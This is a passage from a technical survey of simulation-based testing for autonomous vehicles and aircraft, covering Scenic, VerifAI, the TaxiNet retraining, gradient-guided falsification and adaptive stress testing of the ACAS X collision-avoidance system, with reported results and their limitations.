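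Scenic 3, which Vin and colleagues presented in 2023, added three-dimensional geometry. Earlier versions described a flat world in which every object was a rectangle. A car counted as visible if part of its rectangle lay within the viewing range and angle, even if a lorry stood in the way. Scenic 3 uses the objects' actual shapes and traces lines of sight, which matters in tests meant to hide something from a camera. It also accepts requirements in linear temporal logic, so a tester can limit the order of events in a run without writing a separate monitoring routine.

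### Retraining a car detector

Fremont and colleagues first used Scenic to test a perception network by itself. The network, SqueezeDet, draws boxes around the cars in an image. They generated scenes with Scenic, rendered them in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and measured the network's precision (the share of its boxes that match a car in the image) and recall (the share of the cars in the image that it finds).

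They trained the network on 4,000 pictures from general programs with one to four cars, then tested it on scenes at noon in sunshine and at midnight in rain. Precision fell from 85.7 to 72.8 per cent, while recall changed little, from 94.3 to 92.8 per cent. In the rain at night, the network still found most of the cars but drew more wrong boxes.

A second experiment concerned cars that partly hide one another. The baseline was a network trained on 5,000 pictures from an existing data set, collected while the game's own software drove around. The researchers replaced 250 of these pictures with ones from a short Scenic program that places one car behind another. On a test set of overlapping cars, precision averaged over eight training runs rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent. Precision on the original kind of picture barely changed (from 72.9 to 73.1 per cent). If the reported spreads are standard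 deviations over the eight runs, the gain on overlapping cars is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. The rise in recall, from 65.7 to 67.3 per cent, is about one standard error and could be chance.

The third experiment started from a picture of one car in which the network detected three. The researchers wrote variants of the scene, each changing some features and keeping the rest. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3 per cent, while changing only the background left it at 50.5, so the background was not the main cause. Further variants suggested that the network performed poorly on cars close to the camera. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training set with pictures of close cars, precision on the general test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, although recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6. Training instead with cropped, flipped and blurred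 copies of the original picture, a common form of data augmentation, lowered precision to 78.7 per cent.

These experiments show that a program, unlike a single counterexample, lets the tester vary one feature at a time and find out which features the failure depends on. But all the test images came from the same game, and the network did not control a car, so the results do not show how many crashes the retraining would prevent.

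### Predicting other drivers

*A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (Indaheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses Scenic to test LaneGCN, a neural network that uses the recent movements of nearby vehicles to predict where they will go. The paper presents a library of 25 Scenic programs based on recorded traffic and American crash statistics, and reports results for five of them.

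LaneGCN predicts several possible paths for each vehicle, and Indaheng and colleagues counted a miss when every predicted path ended too far from the vehicle's actual position. In three programs, the oncoming vehicle drove straight on or changed lane once, and the miss rate was between 1.6 and 3.4 per cent. In the fourth, the oncoming vehicle turned left across the junction, and the miss rate was 31 per cent. In the fifth, the car carrying the predictor also turned right, and the rate reached 49 per cent. The researchers speculate that turning makes the movements more complex, but the programs differ in several ways, so the results can't isolate the cause.

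The researchers used a VerifAI sampler that favours tests likely to produce large errors. The miss rates are averages over those tests, so plain sampling from the same five programs would give different rates. Comparing the programs is still informative because the gap between 3.4 and 31 per cent is large. As with the car detector, no car in the tests acted on the network's output.

### Requirements in order of priority

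A driver sometimes has to break one rule to keep another, for example by crossing a lane marking to avoid a fallen cyclist. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) combines Scenic programs with 19 driving rules, grouped by priority. In the default order, avoiding collisions comes first and passenger comfort is among the lowest priorities.

A run's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. A rule with $m$ rules below it has a weight of $2^m$, so breaking it always adds more to the score than breaking every rule below it. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks above staying on the road, which ranks above two equally ranked rules, keeping clear of vehicles on the left and keeping clear of vehicles on the right. The weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that hits another car scores at least 8, while a run that breaks only the other three rules scores 6.

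Chang and colleagues compared the rules' order with human judgement, using a data set in which people had chosen the better of two ways to drive through the same situation. The rules agreed with the majority 80.9 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the typical individual did (about 84 per cent).

The benchmark contains 200 programs for common traffic situations and 27 for near-accidents. Chang and colleagues ran 30 tests per program on two planners in the MetaDrive simulator. One planner follows a given path using conventional control, and the other is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the share of runs that broke at least one rule, then the mean score on a scale from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken).

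| Programs | Path-following planner | Learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% (0.127) | 96.9% (0.134) |
| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% (0.124) | 97.7% (0.161) |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% (0.470) | 96.5% (0.252) |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% (0.265) | 92.7% (0.105) |

A run counts as a failure even if the car only strays from the centre of its lane or accelerates uncomfortably, so a high failure percentage does not necessarily mean dangerous driving. The scores are more useful, because the percentages don't show most of the difference between the planners in near-accidents. There, the path-following planner's scores are about twice the learned planner's, so it broke more rules or more important ones. In common traffic, the learned planner did slightly worse.

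A single program can also reveal different kinds of failure. In one program, the tested car drives straight through a junction while an oncoming car turns left. With some parameter values the tested car failed to give way and crashed, and with others it swerved to avoid the crash and left the road.

### Programs written by language models

Chang and colleagues based the 27 near-accident programs on collision reports that companies testing autonomous vehicles had filed in California. They summarised each report in a paragraph and used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the paragraph into a Scenic program. The prompt explained Scenic's structure and gave a few examples. A draft took about 30 seconds and usually needed only minor corrections by hand, mostly to complicated positions and behaviours.

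They do not report how many drafts ran without correction, or how many matched the original report. A draft may fail to compile, or it may compile but contain requirements that no scene can meet. It may also run without errors but describe a different accident, for instance with the other car coming from the wrong side. The first two faults show up as soon as someone runs the draft, but a person has to compare the simulation with the report to find the third. ScenicNL, an earlier system from 2024, feeds errors back to the language model for another attempt, which helps only with faults that a program can detect.

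Even a program that is faithful to the collision report contains invented details. The report describes one event with one speed and one distance, so somebody has to choose ranges around those values to turn it into a distribution. Here the language model chose the initial ranges.

### OpenSCENARIO and Autoware

OpenSCENARIO, the car industry's standard for describing test scenarios, has two branches. The older one uses XML files to describe a concrete scenario, in which every position and speed has a fixed value. The newer one is a separate language that lets the tester state constraints, so one description covers many concrete scenarios. Scenic differs mainly in making probability distributions a central part of the language. Fremont and colleagues compared it with M-SDL, a related commercial language in which distributions are optional.

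Ito and Azumi also consider Scenic easier to read and learn, partly because it resembles Python, but they had already chosen it for their own toolchain and did not test this claim on users. OpenSCENARIO has the advantage that industrial tools support it. The standard test framework for Autoware accepted only OpenSCENARIO, so Ito and Azumi had to write a new interpreter for Scenic. They also had to convert Autoware's road maps into a form that Scenic could use. A team that wants many variations of a situation has more to gain from this work than a team that repeats a fixed set of tests after each software update, which may have little reason to do it.

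Their toolchain, VAST, tests whether roadside sensors help a car avoid vehicles it cannot see. In each scenario, another car ignores a traffic signal at a junction where buildings block the view. Autoware crashed in 39 of 50 runs with its own sensors alone and in 20 of 50 when it also received the positions of hidden vehicles. This is close to a best case for the roadside sensors, because the simulator supplied exact positions without delays or lost messages. Autoware behaves slightly differently from run to run, so replaying a scene that ended in a crash may not reproduce the crash.

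### Whose distribution?

Whoever writes a Scenic program chooses its distribution, so a failure rate under the program need not resemble the rate on the road. Ito and Azumi doubled the number of dangerously close encounters by changing the program while keeping the software and the junction the same. They first placed the other vehicle at random along the approach to the junction and released it after a random delay. Ten of 25 runs produced a dangerously close encounter, which they defined by how narrowly the two vehicles missed each other in time. When they instead placed the vehicle near the junction and released it as the tested car approached, 20 of 25 runs did.

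This freedom helps in finding failures. The second program needed 110 seconds of computing per close encounter instead of 260. But the percentage is not a measure of safety.

Fremont and colleagues tested a driving program in the simulator CARLA. The tested car turned right at a junction and had to stay more than 5 metres from a crossing car. It failed in about 21 per cent of 2,000 runs on one map and 17 per cent on another. In every run, the crossing car ran a red light at a speed drawn uniformly between 5 and 12 metres per second. These failure rates therefore apply only to encounters with drivers who run red lights, and only if those drivers' speeds follow the same distribution.

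Comparing two systems under the same program avoids some of this difficulty, since both face the same tests, but the result can still depend on the mix of conditions. Suppose planner A fails in 1 per cent of dry runs and 10 per cent of wet ones, and planner B fails in 2 and 4 per cent. If half the runs are wet, A fails in 5.5 per cent of all runs and B in 3 per cent. If one run in twenty is wet, A fails in about 1.5 per cent and B in 2.1 per cent, which reverses the ranking. Reporting wet and dry runs separately lets readers apply their own weights.

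Engineers can also base the distribution on data. Fremont and colleagues took car colours from sales statistics, and a program can likewise draw the gap between two cars from recorded traffic. To estimate how often the system would fail on the road, engineers would need the operational distribution, which is how often each situation occurs where the system is used and how its details vary. They could then give less weight to situations that the program produces too often, but no weighting can account for failures in situations it never produces.

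## Case studies of neural-network perception and control

The Scenic experiments with the car detector SqueezeDet and the trajectory predictor LaneGCN counted each network's errors, but neither network controlled a car. When a network is part of a control loop, the tester has to find the errors that make the whole system fail. Searching all possible images for these errors is infeasible, especially because a car's camera takes several each second.

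### Where the classifier's answer decides the outcome

In their braking study, Dreossi and colleagues split the search into two smaller ones, a method they call compositional falsification. The first search covers the car's starting speed and distance, and replaces the real network with two hypothetical ones, one always right and one always wrong. The second covers images and doesn't simulate the car.

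In their main example, a car starts at up to 40 miles per hour and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, which it must not hit. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, so the braking system relies on the camera and its classifier only beyond that. The method has five steps:

1. Simulate the car with a classifier that is always right, and record the safe starting conditions, $U^+$.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong, which gives $U^-$.
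3. Keep the conditions that are safe only with the always-right classifier, $U^+ \setminus U^-$. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
4. Look for pictures that match conditions in this region and that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system with those conditions and pictures, and check the trajectory against the requirement.

The search for misclassified pictures uses a program that draws a car on a desert road. It varies three numbers rather than individual pixels: the car's sideways position, its distance from the camera, and the brightness. The starting distance fixes one of these, which leaves two to search.

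Dreossi and colleagues tested AlexNet and Inception-v3, two image classifiers trained on the public ImageNet dataset. They sampled 1,000 pictures spread evenly over three dimensions of variation and interpolated between the results to map where each network was likely to fail. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognise them in either lane, perhaps because its training set contained too few centred cars.

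The researchers used the map to find crashes. In one run, the car started at 27 miles per hour, 45 metres from another car in the middle of a dimly lit road, and hit it. When the researchers moved only the obstacle, placing it to the side, where AlexNet should recognise it, the car stayed 9 metres away. This comparison links the crash to the misclassification. Other errors were harmless. Starting at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres away, the car avoided a collision despite the error. Inception-v3 failed to recognise one car just 4.9 metres away, but the system uses radar at that distance.

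The researchers also built a braking system that detects cows, using a different simulator and a small network that was 95 per cent accurate on its validation images. They varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, without using the imaginary classifiers. They found a cluster of misclassified images, most of which led to a collision in simulation.

As with a surrogate model, the final simulation removes false alarms but can't find failures that the earlier steps excluded. A generator that varies three features will never reveal an error caused by fog or a second car. The interpolated maps also mispredicted AlexNet's output on about 9 per cent of 300 test pictures and Inception-v3's on about 17 per cent.

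The method can also miss failures, because the two imaginary classifiers represent the best and worst cases only if extra errors always make matters worse. Suppose the controller restarts a half-second check whenever the classifier changes its answer. The car might stop in time with a classifier that always detects the obstacle, and also with one that never does, because the radar takes over at 30 metres. But a classifier that keeps changing its answer could restart the check just before the radar takes over and delay the brakes for too long. The method leaves this starting point out of the region of uncertainty because the car is safe with both imaginary classifiers.

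### VerifAI

Position, distance and brightness form a small *semantic feature space*, a search space whose dimensions describe the scene instead of its pixels. *VerifAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) is a general toolkit that builds on this idea. The tester supplies a requirement, a simulator containing the system, and a feature space, which can be a set of ranges or a Scenic program. VerifAI then runs the usual falsification loop with points in this space as candidates, so a counterexample describes a scene, such as a wet runway at dawn.

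VerifAI offers several samplers for picking points. The uniform random and Halton samplers do not use earlier results. A Halton sequence fills a range evenly by splitting it into ever smaller parts. For a time between 6 am and 6 pm, it can pick noon, then 9 am, 3 pm, 7.30 am and 1.30 pm, so it leaves no large gaps whenever the tester stops. The cross-entropy and Bayesian samplers use the scores of earlier runs to choose the next point. A bandit sampler, added later, divides each feature's range into buckets. It favours buckets that have produced many failures and, like ForeSee, adds a bonus for options it has tried less often.

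*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these samplers on seven driving scenarios in CARLA, with half an hour for each. The bandit sampler found more counterexamples than the Halton sampler. It found slightly fewer than the cross-entropy sampler, but they were more varied. For debugging, that variety may be worth the small loss, since an engineer learns little more from a hundred versions of one crash than from a few. Running five simulators in parallel raised the number of simulations by a factor of 2.7 to 5.0.

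In another experiment, the tested car had to stay at least 5 metres from each of five other cars. When Viswanadha and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if the car came too close to all five, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures, because its search didn't use partial failures as feedback. The bandit sampler kept the runs that broke the most important requirements and used them to guide later sampling. With the requirements ranked and five simulators running, it broke all five requirements.

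The monitor can compute robustness from a temporal-logic formula or use any other scoring function, which helps when robustness stops changing. For a rule about staying on the road, Chang and colleagues measured how much of the car was outside the permitted area. That number stops growing once the whole car has left the road, so they added a term for the car's distance from the road.

VerifAI records counterexamples in an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature. For ordered features such as distance, it can use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the failures vary most. For unordered features such as colour, it can list the most common values. In a demonstration by Dreossi and colleagues, a car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind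 them was orange, so the car changed lane too late and crashed.

If most failing rows contain an orange vehicle, colour is a likely cause, but the sampler could also produce this pattern. A sampler that learns from failures will test more orange vehicles after finding a failure with one, so orange could dominate the table even if colour were irrelevant. To rule this out, the engineer has to compare failure rates between colours or change the colour in a failing scene and rerun it.

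### TaxiNet

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI for a complete cycle of testing, diagnosing and retraining TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. TaxiNet's neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to the centreline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

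Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started it up to 8 metres away, so the researchers used a weaker requirement:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}\,\big(|\text{distance from centreline}| \le 1.5\big).$$

The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. The tests varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. The X-Plane flight simulator rendered the images and simulated the aircraft. Boeing initially withheld details of the training images, so the Berkeley researchers could not aim their tests at known gaps.

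Random sampling was enough to find failures. In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet violated the requirement 44.8 per cent of the time and left the runway altogether in 9.1 per cent of runs. The researchers then plotted robustness against each feature and found several patterns:

- TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- It veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, which hides the markings.
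- It did badly on clear afternoons, although the pictures were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

Changing only the shadows, which nobody could do on a real runway, is a controlled experiment, so it supports the diagnosis much better than a correlation in the error table would. To find out which component was at fault, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values, much as the braking study used an always-right classifier. All the counterexamples then met the requirement, so the network caused the failures, not the controller.

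The weather results also show a weakness of samplers that score each feature separately, as VerifAI's cross-entropy and bandit samplers do. TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky at 8 am, but did worse under a clear sky at 2 pm. A sampler that scores time and sky separately could learn to favour both times and both kinds of sky, and would then spend about half its runs on the easier combinations.

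For the redesign, the researchers retrained the network on new images, using training sets of the same size as the original.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random samples from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton samples from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

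The improvement came from the choice of images, not from a larger number. However, the new images came from the same Scenic program as the tests, or a version of it with different weights, so part of the gain may reflect a closer match between training and testing. Tests at another airport would show how much of the gain carries over.

Finding a failure was also easier than repairing it. When the network was retrained with extra images of the crossing, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line, and it did worse elsewhere than with the other retrained versions. The researchers also gave the network trained on random samples, which had scored 82 per cent, further training with 20 per cent more images. Ordinary images raised its score to 85 per cent, while images of the crossing lowered it to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues conclude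 that a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though they describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype not intended for deployment.

### Gradients through the loop

TaxiNet failed so often that any sampler would have found its faults. When failures are rare, a search can gain a lot from knowing which way to change the input. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) gets this direction from a linear approximation of the whole control loop, including the network. Simulink can compute the approximation, so the tester needs neither the system's equations nor the network's weights. The method is called gray-box because it uses this limited information about the system's internals.

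The method first simulates an input $w$ and finds the critical time $t_*$, when the trajectory comes closest to a violation, and the nearest violating point $z_*$. It then looks for a change of input that would move the state $x(t_*)$ towards $z_*$. Near the simulated trajectory, small changes approximately follow

$$\delta\dot{x} = A(t)\,\delta x + B(t)\,\delta w,$$

where the matrices $A$ and $B$ come from Simulink. A vector $\lambda(t)$ measures how a small change of state at time $t$ would affect the remaining distance to $z_*$. At the critical time it equals $x(t_*) - z_*$, with zeros for the network's memory, which the requirement does not restrict. The method computes the earlier values by working backwards in time, and from them the change of input:

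$$\dot{\lambda} = -A(t)^{\top}\lambda, \qquad \delta w(t) = -B(t)^{\top}\lambda(t).$$

The method moves the input a small step in this direction, simulates again, and repeats. This is similar to training a network, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights. The network must have smooth activation functions, so the method would need to be extended to handle the popular ReLU function. It can handle recurrent networks, which verification tools of the time generally could not.

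Yaghoubi and Fainekos compared four searches on the steam condenser, running each 50 times with a limit of 60 seconds.

| Search | Successful runs | Mean simulations | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | over 60 s |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87.5 | 15.8 s |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62.3 | 13.1 s |

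Gradient steps alone did not find a violation. From a constant input of 4, they reduced the robustness from 0.206 to 0.0003 and then stalled, and two other starting inputs gave similar results. The combined searches succeeded because they used gradient steps only when the sampler had stopped making progress, and could start again elsewhere. Each simulation took about 0.2 seconds with gradients and 0.1 without, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in simulations.

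The table overstates how much of the improvement is due to gradients. S-TaLiRo, which supplied the black-box searches, builds inputs from a limited number of control points, while the gradient steps could change the input at every moment. The black-box searches may therefore have been unable to build some of the inputs that caused violations. The survey *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also criticised the study for omitting other methods, such as compositional falsification.

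The violations were also small. The condenser's pressure had to stay within a band 0.5 wide, and the average counterexample broke the limit by less than 0.002. In a second example, with a different neural controller, the violation was less than a millionth. A different solver setting could reverse a result this close to the limit, so an engineer should repeat the run with tighter numerical tolerances before acting on it.

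The condenser's controller receives a few measured numbers, whereas a vision-based controller receives camera images. A camera has no equations to linearise, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces it with a learned model that generates images from the system's state. The generated images need not match real ones pixel by pixel, as long as the controller responds to both in the same way. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a learned camera model and starts with uniform sampling, which found most of the failing trajectories in its experiments. It rechecks each violation in higher-precision arithmetic to guard against rounding errors, but a violation could still come from a mistake in the learned camera model.

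### End-to-end driving models

Many recent driving systems use one network for everything from the camera image to the planned path. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving agents in CARLA, including end-to-end networks and a rule-based expert. They changed one measured feature at a time rather than searching for the worst case. In one set of tests, the gap between two parked cars ranged from 3.64 metres down to zero. The tested car is 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers counted any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked, to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. When the gap is blocked, the car should stop.

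Each agent faced a blocked gap 12 times. The rule-based expert and two of the learned agents, TF++ and TFv6, stopped every time, while SimLingo and BridgeDrive hit the parked cars every time. Yet SimLingo averaged a driving score of 52.2 on these runs, while the three agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions, so an agent can gain more from finishing the route than it loses by hitting something. A falsifier that minimised this score would rank a correct stop as a worse failure than SimLingo's collisions.

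Agents that reliably stopped at a blocked gap still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left. Bulat and colleagues also tested a navigation network for a warehouse robot and two fine-tuned versions of it. The fine-tuned versions passed through more gaps without contact, but they no longer stopped at blocked ones. Retraining TaxiNet had likewise improved one behaviour and damaged another, so engineers need to repeat the old tests after every repair.

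Like Autoware, the agents behaved slightly differently from run to run, even with a fixed random seed. An engineer who finds a crash therefore has to run the scene several times to learn whether the crash is typical.

### From a failure to its frequency

TaxiNet's failure rate of 44.8 per cent, like the rates for other Scenic programs, depends on the chosen mix of tests, and the rate in normal use could be higher or lower. Most real aircraft would not begin taxiing 8 metres from the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees, so in this respect the tests were harsher than normal use. But only about 7.5 per cent of the tests started near the crossing where TaxiNet veered off, and an aircraft that taxis the full length of the runway always passes that crossing.

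The diagnosis depends much less on that choice. The shadow experiment would have given the same result if only one test in a hundred had taken place on a clear afternoon, and Boeing could decide that the network needs training images with shadows without knowing how common clear afternoons are.

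## Adaptive stress testing and the most likely failure

Engineers who have found several failures usually want to repair the most likely one first. An ordinary falsifier doesn't help them choose, because it treats all permitted disturbances alike. It may also return failures that no design could prevent. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. A search that can steer the other car freely will find such crashes almost immediately. Stricter steering limits would exclude these crashes, but also swerves that real drivers make.

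Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure under the tester's model of the disturbances, an approach Corso and colleagues call most-likely failure analysis. The search still allows extreme swerves and counts the crashes they cause as failures, but it ranks those crashes below any that need only ordinary driving.

### The formulation

The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Here the state $s_t$ covers the whole simulation at step $t$, including the memory of the system under test. The action $x_t$ is the disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace. The tester's model gives each disturbance a probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$. If $E$ is the set of failure states and the run ends at step $T$, the task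 is to find

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward with three cases:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $R_E$ is zero or positive. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failing, for example the smallest distance between two aircraft. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the failing run with the highest total is the most probable one. All failures earn the same $R_E$, whether the collision is slight or violent.

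The miss distance is optional, but it guides the search as robustness does in ordinary falsification. Without it, every safe run gets the same large penalty, and the search can't distinguish a near miss from a run in which the aircraft never came close to each other.

### Four gusts of wind

Suppose gusts push a drone sideways at four successive steps, and the drone hits a wall if the pushes add up to 6 or more. Each push is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, so the log-density of a push $x$ is $-x^2/2 - 0.92$. The constant is the same for every four-step path, so dropping it leaves a penalty of $x^2/2$ per push, and paths with a lower total penalty are more likely.

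A single push of 6, with none at the other steps, adds 18 to a path's negative log-likelihood. Four pushes of 1.5 add 1.125 each, or 4.5 in total. The difference of 13.5 makes the second path $e^{13.5}$, or about 730,000, times as likely as the first. No failing path adds less than 4.5, because the sum of the squares of pushes with a fixed sum is smallest when the pushes are equal. An ordinary falsifier would accept either path as a counterexample.

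The penalty for a safe ending has to be large. Suppose the tester sets $R_E$ to zero and uses the remaining distance to the wall as the only penalty. Four pushes of 1 lower the log-likelihood by 2 and leave the drone 2 short of the wall, for a total penalty of 4. The most likely failure has a penalty of 4.5, so the highest-scoring run is a safe one. Testers avoid this by adding a large fixed penalty to every safe run. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) used 10,000, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

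### Searching a tree of disturbances

Lee and colleagues search with Monte Carlo tree search, in which each node of the tree stands for the sequence of disturbances so far. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the root, the algorithm repeatedly chooses a branch by its average reward plus a bonus for neglected branches, as ForeSee does.
2. When it reaches a sequence that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node.
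3. It completes the run with disturbances drawn at random from $p$, which is called a rollout.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the path it followed.

Two random draws of a continuous disturbance are never identical, so if the algorithm drew a new disturbance at every visit, it would never return to a branch, and each branch's average would come from a single run. Progressive widening solves this by limiting a node with $N$ visits to roughly $kN^\alpha$ branches. With the settings in the aircraft study, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node has about 25 branches after 100 visits, so the algorithm has tried each one four times on average.

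Lee and colleagues tested collision-avoidance software in the form of a compiled program whose internal state was inaccessible. Their version of the algorithm therefore controls only the simulator's random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" draws. The same seed always produces the same disturbance, so the algorithm can return to any node by replaying the seeds that led there from the start. After each step, the simulator reports the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The system under test can remain a black box, but the algorithm needs the probabilities from the environment model.

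A random seed gives a disturbance drawn from $p$, so likely disturbances come up often. In the drone example, about one seed in 15 gives a push above 1.5, so 25 branches will usually include one or two. A push of 6 or more comes up about once in a billion seeds. But neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm can't take a useful push and try a slightly smaller one. It also can't change one pedestrian's movement while keeping another's, because one seed determines both.

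### Learning a policy

Koren and colleagues replaced the tree with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. The network takes the simulator's state and outputs a mean for each disturbance, and the algorithm samples the disturbances from a normal distribution around these means. After each batch of runs, training makes the disturbances that led to higher rewards more probable. The network can set each disturbance separately and adjust it by small amounts.

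This first network needed access to the simulator's state and retraining for every starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) removed both restrictions with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier steps and takes only the starting conditions and the previous disturbance as inputs. The test scenario was a car approaching a pedestrian, with five starting values for positions and speeds. Splitting each value's range in half gave 32 regions.

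Starting from the centres of these regions, tree search found 21 collisions, separately trained networks of the older kind found 29, and one recurrent network trained on the whole range found 25. The recurrent network's best collision scored better than any found by the other methods. It also found a collision in all 32 regions when the researchers sampled starting points within each region and kept the best result, but this isn't a fair comparison because the other methods had only one starting point per region. Its practical advantage is that one training run covers the whole range, whereas even dividing each value into only three would require 243 separate runs.

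*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) lists two later solvers, Go-Explore and the backward algorithm. Go-Explore comes from research on video games in which rewards are rare. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one and explores from there, which helps when no useful miss distance exists. The backward algorithm starts with a known failure. It trains the agent from a point just before the end of that run, then moves the starting point earlier in stages, so it can turn a crude failure into a more likely one.

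Experts can also choose critical states for the search to start from, such as the moment a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. This requires fewer simulations, but the tester has to account for the probability of reaching the chosen state. Otherwise, the search may report a likely path from a situation that almost never arises. Lee and colleagues had this problem with one aircraft encounter, where they could not tell how the two aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

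### Aircraft on a collision course

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed a successor, ACAS X. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of it as part of the validation team and reported their results to the developers before the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

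The starting positions for the two aircraft came from a statistical model fitted to radar records of American airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction exactly, starting 5 seconds after the first and 3 seconds after each later one. The search controlled how they flew when they weren't following an instruction. A run failed if there was a near mid-air collision, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

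Tree search with 2,000 simulations per encounter found such a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. When Lee and colleagues gave plain random sampling the same computing time on these encounters, it found none. In another test, three aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre, and tree search with 1,000 simulations per encounter found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. Where tree search found no failure, nobody knows whether one was possible.

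Several failures depended on timing. In one encounter, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the 5-second delay before the pilot began climbing. The pilot was then climbing from below the other aircraft, and the instruction to reverse came too late. One failure with three aircraft occurred because the systems coordinate in pairs, with one aircraft climbing and the other descending. All three received conflicting messages and were told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they came together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search could find faults that mattered to them.

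Many other failures happened only when pilots flew in ways they rarely do, such as turning at 1.5 times the standard rate or initially manoeuvring against an instruction. The most likely failure of a mature system can still be extremely unlikely. Some of these failures were even less likely than the model implied, because the simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that ACAS X gives pilots before its first instruction. Those warnings make sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft less common.

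### Comparing two systems

A developer replacing an old system also wants to know where the new one does worse. Lee and colleagues extended the method to this question by running two simulators with the same seeds, one with the new system and one with the old. The reward increases if the new system fails and the old one doesn't, and if the disturbances in both simulations are likely.

The search started from 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each, for a total of 27,000. ACAS X failed and TCAS did not in 28 of these paths, which came from 10 of the starting encounters. With the roles reversed, TCAS failed and ACAS X did not in 39 paths from 22 encounters.

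Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the counts favoured ACAS X, as earlier studies based on random sampling had done. However, the counts are weak evidence of the difference in risk, because the search selects its paths and those from the same starting encounter can be very similar. The paper also cites results from 75 million simulated encounters, which are a much better basis for comparing overall risk. In those simulations, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 17 per cent lower with ACAS X.

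The individual paths show developers weaknesses that an average can't. ACAS X tends to give its instructions later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts, but in some encounters where an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast, the later instruction left too little time. A designer can decide whether fewer alerts are worth that weakness.

### Pedestrians and blame

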